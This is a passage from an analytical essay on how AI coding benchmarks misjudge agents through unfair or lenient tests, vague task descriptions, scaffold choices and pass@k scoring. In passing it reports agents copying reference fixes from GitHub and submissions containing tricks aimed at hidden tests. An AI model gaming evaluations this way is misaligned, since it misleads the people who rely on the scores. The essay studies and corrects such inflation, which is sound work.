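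*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the smallest useful addition. Its method selects a new name only if the reference patch defines it and the tests use it, or the other way round. The agent then gets the name, what kind of thing it is, which file it belongs in, and, for a function, its arguments. In one task, an agent has to add a function that chooses a language setting for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The short hint gives this signature and the file:

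```python
get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)
```

A full hint would also give the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and would be thirteen times as long. DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 68 *SWE-Bench Pro* tasks with different amounts of help:

| Added to the problem statement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 (10%) |
| Names | 15 (22%) |
| Names, types, files and arguments | 20 (29%) |
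| The same, plus descriptions of the behaviour | 49 (72%) |

The jump in the last row could mean that the descriptions clarified vague requests or that they gave away the solution, and the experiment can't separate the two. The size of the jump is also doubtful, because each condition had only one attempt per task, and the same model solved only 19 of the 68 tasks in another run that provided the same types of information in a different layout. GPT 5.6 Luna, a stronger model, went from 38 solved tasks to 50 when given names, types, files and arguments, which suggests that missing interface details hold back strong models too.

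Short hints like these seem a sensible minimum for tests that call new functions directly. They would easily fix pylint-4551, but they would not help with the SymPy task, whose description omits whole features, or with the "0-0-0" test, which depends on a value.

Longer descriptions also leave more room for mistakes. In a *SWE-Bench Pro* task about tables of contents, the description prescribes the exact spacing of the output, and its example starts with one space. OpenAI found that the hidden tests require two. In another task, the instructions say to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agent configurations did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test checks for "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending. Here the reference patch itself doesn't do what the description requires, so an agent that follows its instructions gets a worse score. D no longer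 lies inside R, and the other half of the formula fails as well.

### Testing only what a user can observe

A builder could leave `get_annotation` out of the tests instead of revealing it. A test for the pylint task could run pyreverse on the example class and check whether the diagram shows a type next to `a`. Any solution that produced the right diagram would pass, however its code was organised. The test would still have to allow some variation, since the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`.

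*ProgramBench* takes this approach to its limit. Its tests check only how the rebuilt program behaves, so they don't depend on function names or even on the programming language. Vetto explains that the documentation gives only part of the specification, and agents have to find out the rest by experimenting with their working copy of the original. This copy brings D close to R, so few tests can fall outside D.

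Most maintenance tasks have no such working copy, because the requested behaviour doesn't exist yet. Observable behaviour can also include arbitrary choices, which is why the "0-0-0" test is unfair even though it checks only what a function returns. Some useful work, such as making code easier to change, may have no effect that a test can detect.

### Writing the tests from the description

Another option is to ignore the tests in the pull request and write new ones from the description. This keeps the tests focused on the request, but the test writer can misread it or fill a gap with a guess. Someone working only from the issue about Django's crashing date widget, for example, would have to decide what the widget should return. Testing for any difference from the reference patch instead turns every incidental choice the developers made into a requirement. Yao and colleagues therefore write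 new tests from the description and keep only those that the reference patch passes.

Language models can't yet write this kind of test reliably. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four coding agents a specification and a correct implementation, and had them write checks for other implementations. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. When checks rejected correct implementations, it was because they asserted more than the specification required, as the pull-request tests do. So if generated tests replace a developer's tests and nobody reviews them, they could easily add unfair requirements of their own.

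Builders can also do the reverse and rewrite the description until it supports the tests. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different families reviewed each description alongside the original code and the hidden tests, but without the reference patch. They judged whether the description gave a competent engineer all the information needed to pass, without dictating how to write the code. The builders accepted a description only if all three models approved the same text. Keeping the reference patch out of the review is a good precaution, because a reviewer who has seen the solution tends to find the description clear. But the reviewers and the authors had all seen the tests, as the paper acknowledges, and this could have the same effect.

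### Adapting the tests to each solution

Senior SWE-Bench uses short requests and tests that can vary. Snorkel AI contrasts the long Google Books description with one of its own requests, which is 639 characters long, contains no names from the code, and reads like a message to a colleague. Fixed tests that call new functions could hardly grade solutions to such a request fairly, because each agent would choose its own names for those functions.

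The benchmark therefore uses a validation agent, a second agent that writes behavioural tests adapted to each submission. Experts give it a recipe describing what to test. For a task like the pylint one, the recipe might be to draw a diagram of a class with type hints and confirm that the types appear. The validation agent could then read the submitted code, work out how to generate the diagram, and write a test that uses whatever functions the coding agent had created.

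This removes the need to choose between leaving details to guesswork and giving away the design. It also allows tests of practices that the codebase depends on but the request doesn't mention, which a long list of requirements would have to spell out. However, submissions no longer get identical tests. The validation agent might test one solution more thoroughly than another, or mistake its own error for a bug in the submission. The validation procedure stays fixed, but the verdict now depends partly on how well a language model performs in a particular run. Anyone comparing two scores would want to know how often the validation agent reaches the same verdict on the same code, and how often a human expert agrees with it.

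Besides using the validation agent, Senior SWE-Bench requires each submission to pass a set of fixed checks and meet thresholds for quality, including limits on unnecessary code and a measure of how well it follows the project's practices. The top result on its leaderboard was 24.0%, from Claude Opus 4.8. A submission that works but is bloated counts as a failure, so this figure is not comparable with a resolve rate on SWE-bench.

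### Requiring every test to pass, or giving partial credit

The damage from a bad test depends on the scoring rule. SWE-bench requires every test to pass, so a single unfair test can reject a correct solution. This rule is reasonable when the tests are sound, because a fix shouldn't break other features, but it becomes very demanding as the number of tests grows. *ProgramBench* averages about 1,244 tests per program. If a rebuilt program independently had a 99.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all only about 29% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, because one bug can break many tests, but the calculation helps explain why a program can be nearly right and still count as unresolved.

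Partial credit, usually the share of tests passed, distinguishes a nearly correct patch from a useless one. It also reduces the effect of one unfair test among many. But the builder has to choose carefully which tests earn credit. A typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If every test earned equal credit, an agent that changed nothing would score 51 out of 52, or 98%. A sensible rule would give credit only for fail-to-pass tests, and either apply a separate penalty to patches that break existing features or reject them.

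Partial credit also makes the mix of tests matter more. If several hundred tests check a program's help messages and only a few check its calculations, an agent can earn most of the marks by copying the messages. Vetto tries to prevent this by removing tests that repeat one another or that a dummy program can pass. Even then, a score of 80% doesn't mean a user would find the program 80% as useful as a complete one, since the failed tests might be the ones that check whether it can save a file.

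Under either rule, a submission gets no credit from a test file that can't start. In pylint-4551, this would happen to an agent that gave the function a different name. Partial credit is most informative on large tasks whose tests run independently and cover separate features. For a small bug fix, requiring every test to pass is usually closer to what the person who reported the bug wants, provided the tests require nothing beyond the fix.

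## Validating tasks before release and auditing them afterwards

Builders can catch many faulty tasks before release with five checks, listed here roughly in order of cost:

1. The reference patch passes the hidden tests.
2. An empty patch, which changes nothing, fails them.
3. Repeated runs on the same code give the same verdict.
4. Somebody who has seen only the description and the repository solves the task, and that solution passes.
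5. Reviewers compare the description with the tests and judge whether the tests are fair.

A program can check the reference patch, the empty patch and the repeated runs, but a person, or a language model used instead, has to do the blind attempt and the fairness review.

### Checks that a program can run

If the developers' own fix fails the tests, either the environment is broken or the tests are wrong. An audit of 138 tasks for *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-writing benchmark, found seven whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. Builders also have to repeat this check after release, because a task can stop working when the software around it changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that language models auditing the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, often disagreed about which ones had drifted. Drift always broke the reference solution,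 so running that solution found every case. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

A reference patch that passes the tests is weak evidence that the tests are correct, since the same developers usually wrote both. An independent review of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks found one, from a program called flipt, in which both the patch and the tests were wrong. The developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests required this behavior, so the reference patch passes and a correct patch would fail.

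A task's tests must reject an empty patch, or an agent could earn credit by doing nothing. The tests for all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* do so, and they accept the reference patch. A nearly correct patch is a better check of the tests because an empty one is the easiest wrong answer to reject. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changed lines from reference patches for 106 DeepSWE tasks, and in 36 of the tasks such a patch still received full credit, though some of the missing blocks may not have been needed to meet the request. The *CodeAssay* reviewers found an incorrect solution that passed the tests in 59 of their 138 tasks.

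Repeated runs expose flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. Badertdinov and colleagues required three matching runs, but that only catches the worst cases. A test that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, and once in the benchmark it will reject one correct patch in twenty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* drops sixteen SWE-Bench Pro tasks that increased this risk by listing a whole test file as a single required test, so that any unrelated failure in the file would fail a correct patch.

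### Checks that need a reader

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers revised unclear task descriptions. For each revision, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the revised description. The revision was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

A successful attempt shows that the description was enough for one engineer, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions, because the engineer may have happened to make the same choices as the original developers. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of mined tasks for training agents, for this problem. Two language models read each condition in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. A coding agent then wrote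 a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a patch that a model considered reasonable.

A model judged what counted as "reasonable" here, but a follow-up suggests that most of the faults were real. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to 184 descriptions and had a small model try the tasks again. On average, it succeeded 2.1 more times out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed about the same. In one case, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

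Language models can also do the fairness review, and the better ones largely agree with each other. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, scored 0.80 for agreement on the main defect in each Terminal-Bench task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cheaper models scored between 0.55 and 0.77 on the simpler question of whether a task had any defect. But reviewers can agree and still miss problems, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

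### What human review missed in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers assigned to each task. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they rated how clearly the issue described the problem and whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, each on a scale from 0 to 3 where higher meant worse. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

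A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows the kind of problem the reviewers were looking for. In the issue, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The test requires a deprecation warning that the issue never mentions, with exact wording that the developers settled while discussing the pull request.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Altogether, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI built the final set of 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. Scores also rose within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

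The review concentrated on one kind of error, and neither of its ratings covered whether a wrong solution could pass the tests. Reviewers who noticed that a wrong solution could pass were able to report it only under a general question about other problems. The name "Verified" therefore does not mean that the tests were thorough.

The reviewers also missed many unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests, like the one in the pylint task, affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks, wide tests like SymPy's affected 18.8%, and other problems affected 5.1%.

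The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests are a common reason for a strong model to fail. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests can't have rejected its correct patches very often. If none of those 362 had a flaw, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because o3 may have guessed or remembered details that some of the tests unfairly required.

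Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect in SWE-Gym. Among tasks their model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% among tasks it sometimes solved. About a quarter of the passing patches were wrong, and this share stayed between 19% and 36% regardless of how often the model passed the task. An audit that starts from failed tasks will therefore find many tests that reject correct fixes but may miss tests that accept wrong ones.

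### Broken tasks and high scores in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

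These are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They may be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no deeper review.

The independent review of 100 tasks, published in February, had found that lenient tests were the most common problem, and many barely checked the requested feature. OpenAI's agents flagged only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks for this problem, and its engineers flagged 9.4%. The filter may explain part of the difference, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and overly lenient tests don't cause failures. The 100 tasks were sampled at random, which avoids this bias, but a single reviewer working with a language model labeled them.

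By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. This score is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can still pass some broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105.

Some of these passes come from lenient tests, which make a task easier. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing the expected name, remembering the original patch or finding it online. The 80.3% therefore includes some undeserved passes, and the remaining 19.7% includes correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected.

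*SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows how much repairing tasks can change results. Its builders repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. The main problem was the grading setup in 247 of these tasks, a requirement missing from the description in 141, and insufficient tests in 34. The 66% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes many adjustments to grading scripts that may never have changed a verdict. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, no system tried had solved the original versions of 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

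The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the repaired set, so a leading agent's failure on the original tasks was often weak evidence that it lacked the ability. But the builders hardly changed the hidden tests. They discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests instead of strengthening the tests. Any lenient tests they overlooked remain, so some of the 99.4% could be false passes.

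### Finding wrong submissions that passed

Finding false passes requires new tests, and someone has to decide what behavior those tests should require. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench, then ran them on the reference patches and on submissions that had passed. When a submission behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests were inadequate. For example, one task from the charting library seaborn requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in x and y. The original test covers only points where both values are missing, and one patch that passed it crashed when only x was missing.

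*UTBoost* found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It also found that the grader misread test logs. In one Django task, the grader recorded the message "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Together, added tests and a corrected log reader exposed 345 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of SWE-bench.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. Their program finds code related to the reference patch that the existing tests don't run, and a language model writes tests for it. The model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to reject them. If a test rejects a patch that at least two of three models consider equivalent to the reference patch, the program loosens the test. On SWE-bench Verified, 11,041 patches from the top 30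 systems had passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some of these rejections are debatable, because the expected results in the new tests come largely from the reference patch. One Django task was to change how a database password is passed to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches that didn't do this failed a new test in which the password is not text. These patches may have a real bug, or the test may cover a case that the issue didn't require them to handle.

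*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests on which two patches behave differently. According to Yao and colleagues, human reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, and couldn't decide whether most of them were wrong.

### TestJack

TestJack, the audit method that Yao and colleagues described in October 2026, examines each passing submission separately:

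1. An audit agent prepares three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference patch and one unchanged.
2. It splits the description into individual requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests cover.
3. It searches the submission for code that the hidden tests never run, tricks aimed at the tests, and ordinary bugs.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test based on the requirement. It keeps the test only if the reference patch passes and the submission fails.
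5. A reviewer agent compares the test with the description, without treating the reference patch as a source of requirements, and rejects any test that demands too much.

If at least one test survives, TestJack refutes the submission. Anyone who doubts the verdict can rerun that test.

A SWE-Bench Pro task from Navidrome, a music server, shows why this can be worthwhile. The description calls for a new database column to store the paths of album images, but the only graded test checks whether a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scan but never created the column, and its solution passed. TestJack's new test set up a database and found that the column was missing.

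Navidrome's existing tests would have caught this too, but the benchmark doesn't run them. Similarly, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found that SWE-bench's grading ignores test files that the original pull request didn't modify, and that this significantly inflates scores. Running more of a project's own tests would be an easy improvement.

TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, which lowered the overall resolution rate from 50.6% to 33.2%:

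| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Resolution rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

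The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted submissions. Without it, the refuted share falls from 34.4% to 18.6%. DeepSWE did badly even though its builders wanted to avoid the weaknesses of mined tests. SWE-bench Verified did best, perhaps because many of its fixes are only a line or two long and leave less room for untested mistakes.

TestJack refuted 7.6% of the passes on SWE-bench Verified, far below the 19.78% that *SWE-ABS* rejected. The two audits used different submissions, so the gap doesn't show which one is more accurate. Yao and colleagues also ran *SWE-ABS* on the other three benchmarks in the table, excluding SWE-Bench Pro. It rejected only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack had refuted, and about half of its rejections conflicted with TestJack's verdicts. Yao and colleagues argue that tests written in advance can't cover every way a submission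 might go wrong.

TestJack corrects its 33.2% figure for false passes but not for false rejections, so the true rate could be higher. It also discards a valid test if the reference patch gets the tested behaviour wrong. In the flipt task, it would discard any test of the correct behaviour.

Vague descriptions cause more trouble. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag showing whether a text window is "following the end" of a log, but doesn't say what that means when automatic scrolling is off. The reference patch sets the flag to false in that case. All 30 submissions that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true, which is just as sensible. TestJack doesn't count a requirement against a submission if the description doesn't state it and more than half of the models ignore it. By this measure, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have an ambiguous requirement. The rule is reasonable, but it excuses a mistake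 that most models share.

A refuted submission may also be mostly good. In another DeepSWE task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS, although the task description allows only HTTPS. This counts as one refutation, the same as Navidrome's missing column. The 34.4% is the share of passing submissions with at least one confirmed fault, and many of them could be useful after a small correction.

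A cheaper version of TestJack audits up to three submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on the task's other submissions. It found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of its refutations, partly because one test based on a doubtful reading of a task can reject every submission to it. The cheaper version is more useful for finding suspicious tasks than for correcting scores.

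### How the two kinds of error combine

False rejections lower a score and false passes raise it. Let c be the true share of submissions that meet the request, r the share of correct submissions that the tests reject, and f the share of incorrect submissions that they pass. Then:

observed rate = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f

Suppose that r is 0.1 and f is 0.2. An agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks gets

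0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%,

and an agent that solves 70% gets

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%.

Both scores are close to the truth, even though the tests are wrong about 14 of the first agent's 100 submissions (6 false rejections and 8 false passes). A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's tests are sound. The errors also shrink the gap between the agents from ten points to seven. In general, the measured gap is the true gap times 1 − r − f, so telling two agents apart takes more runs.

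The value f is the share of all incorrect submissions that pass the original tests, so it differs from the 34.4% of passes that TestJack refuted. If the original tests never rejected correct work, TestJack's overall figures imply that 66.8 of every 100 submissions were incorrect and that 17.4 of those passed, which gives an f of about 26%.

The calculation above gives both agents the same error rates, but real agents' rates may differ. Suppose the weaker agent tends to make mistakes that the tests don't cover, so its f is 0.4. Its score becomes 0.54 + 0.16 = 70%, above the better agent's 69%. An agent that uses a project's visible tests thoroughly might produce this pattern, because it would fix the errors those tests reveal and leave the rest. The changes of rank in *SWE-ABS* suggest that such differences occur in practice, though overly strict new tests could also have caused some of the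 changes.

### Checking the results instead of the tasks

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds benchmarks from code changes at Meta and checks each benchmark as a whole, using the scores it produces. In the five benchmarks studied, a language model graded each submission by comparing it with the change Meta had accepted. The checks are label-free, meaning nobody has to judge individual tasks. A model known to be stronger must beat a weaker one by at least five points, and every pass rate must lie between 10% and 85%. The system can also require similar results from repeated runs, but the team didn't use that check for these five benchmarks.

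If a candidate benchmark fails, an agent changes how it selects or presents the tasks and tries again. A system that keeps adjusting a benchmark until the expected model wins might produce nothing except the expected ranking, so Shahidi and colleagues tested the finished benchmarks on models that had played no part in building them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, which matches their order of release. The team also shuffled results between models so that no real ranking existed. At most 1.4% of simulated attempts, each allowing five random draws of tasks, then satisfied the checks.

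They also broke the grader on purpose. One version compared submissions with the wrong reference patches and failed every submission. Another read only the agent's account of its work and never looked at the code. It passed between 90% and 96% of submissions, yet its average scores still put the models in the right order. In the formula, a very high f squeezes the scores together without necessarily reversing their order. Only the 85% limit caught this grader, so a check of the ranking alone would have missed it.

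The checks can also reject good graders. On a sample of 52 tasks, the real grader failed the five-point rule because too few tasks separated the models. It passed only under a looser rule that the team had set beforehand.

Engineers then reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks and rated six poor. Of 58 verdicts, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were "fail" verdicts on tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the accepted change, such as particular values. The label-free checks can't detect this kind of unfairness when it lowers every model's score by a similar amount.

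## Fixing the rules of a run: tools, budget, attempts and grading

Even on sound tasks, a model's score depends on how the evaluator runs it. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, the prompt, the budget, what the agent can access while it works, where the grader runs, and how many attempts count. If two evaluators choose differently, the gap between their scores may have little to do with the models.

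### The prompt, the effort setting and the budget

A single line in the prompt can affect whether a model passes. Epoch AI tells every model not to modify the tests, because otherwise a model might rename a method while tidying the code and then fail hidden tests that use the old name.

Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation they use to answer. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that changing this setting can change the quality of the work even when the model's name and the scaffold stay the same. Evaluators also need to check that the setting took effect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a case in which the setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did not reach the hosting company, so all three effort levels performed the same.

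A benchmark that limits time, calls or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) also needs a rule for what happens when an agent reaches the limit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives each attempt 50 minutes and tests whatever patch exists at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, and 65 of those patches passed anyway. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 84.8%.

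A benchmark with a tight time limit partly measures speed. That may be what the evaluator wants, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed most of this effect by allowing eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely or never use up.

### The machine, the internet and the grader

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for one Claude model and one scaffold across six machine configurations. The strictest configuration killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest configuration.

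Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. With more than that, agents could use methods that had previously been impossible. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they crash before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. On SWE-bench, where most tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises doubting any lead of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

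The evaluator also decides which tests to put in the container, because an agent that can run the grading tests while it works has a different task from one that can't.

With internet access, an agent may be able to look up the published fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that, during development, a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The difference of 114 is a rough measure of how much copying inflated the results, though the model would probably have failed a few on any rerun, because the 351 included only tasks it had solved the first time. The benchmark's final rules allow a connection only to the model. Epoch AI also blocks the network, and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue, because it contains the fix. Without a network, the agent can't download missing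 packages, so the container has to include everything the task needs.

The grader can run in the container the agent used or in a fresh one, but a used container may hold leftovers that change the verdict. In one set of SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs, two scaffolds supplied a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. For the main results, the builders apply only the agent's patch to a fresh container. If that verdict differs from the one in the used container, they grade the patch twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three verdicts from fresh containers.

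These choices determine whether a benchmark has what Shao, Chen and colleagues call protocol validity in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026). A score is evidence of an ability only if the rules of the run make that ability necessary for earning the score. An agent that can download Django's newline patch doesn't need to know how to fix the bug, so a pass isn't evidence that it does, even if no rule forbade the download. Audits of existing benchmarks have found runs in which agents earned credit without the intended ability.

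### One scaffold for every model, or each developer's own product

SWE-bench's developers compare models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line. According to their page on SWE-bench Verified, they don't tune this setup to raise scores. They label each result with the mini-SWE-agent version, because version 2 changed how models issue commands, and its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI's common scaffold adds two editing tools in the styles Anthropic and OpenAI use. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it reran key models and left the older results out of its main graph.

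The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, another scaffold that offers only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the team also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own product, and listed the scores that OpenAI had published:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
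| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Two Claude models showed no such drop. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored within 0.2 points of Anthropic's figure for it. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but trails it by 4.3 points on the developers' own figures.

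Both comparisons have drawbacks. With a common scaffold, only the model differs between runs, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Gorinova and colleagues note that developers may train a model with particular tools, and a model trained with Codex's tools could do worse with a bare command line. Scores from the developers' products are closer to what users get, but each score reflects both the model and the engineering around it, and a developer can tune a product to do well on the benchmark. Epoch AI suggests comparing models on a standard scaffold, and using the leading products to measure the best that current systems can do. That seems sensible, as long as nobody puts both kinds of score in the same ranking.

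Measurements from 2026 disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Some of the gaps are very wide. CAIS found one of 25% between Codex and Terminus-2 for the older GPT-5. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gorinova and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. But the leaderboard's entries come from different organisations, which may have used different settings or tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark, so the scaffold may not account for all 21.8 points. (It is still striking that the lowest of the nine scores came from the product made by the model's own developer.)

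Other controlled comparisons mostly find smaller effects. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks and found gaps of two and eight points, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested four models on sequences of requests in mini-SWE-agent and three other scaffolds. In the twelve comparisons with mini-SWE-agent, the other scaffold was never clearly better and was clearly worse in five.

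METR, a research organisation, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to half. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a very simple loop, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's scaffold. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

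I suspect much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and benchmarks used. The weaker models, Inkling and the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, depended most on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved over 95% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, so a better scaffold could improve their scores only slightly.

The effect on token use can be much larger. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with similar scores. Vats and Golev found a fortyfold difference between two scaffolds, Goose and OpenCode, though they caution that the scaffolds may count tokens differently.

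### How many attempts count, and who picks among them

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes. Some reports also give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks. It passes the first task four times, the second twice and the third never. Its pass@1 is the average of 100%, 50% and 0%, which is 50%. Its pass@2 is the average chance that at least one of two attempts, picked at random from the four, passes. On the second task, only one of the six possible pairs consists of two failures, so the chance is 5/6. Pass@2 is therefore (1 + 5/6 + 0)/3, or about 61%.

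The general formula, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use, is, for one task:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here m is the number of attempts, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all tasks.

In the example, the score rises when k is 2 because the hidden tests grade both patches and one pass is enough. The agent is no better at the second task. A user who receives two patches doesn't have those tests, and choosing at random gives a 50% chance of a working patch on that task, the same as pass@1. So pass@k assumes an outside judge who can recognise the successful attempt. How much of the gain a real product keeps depends on how well it chooses between patches, for instance by running tests the agent wrote.

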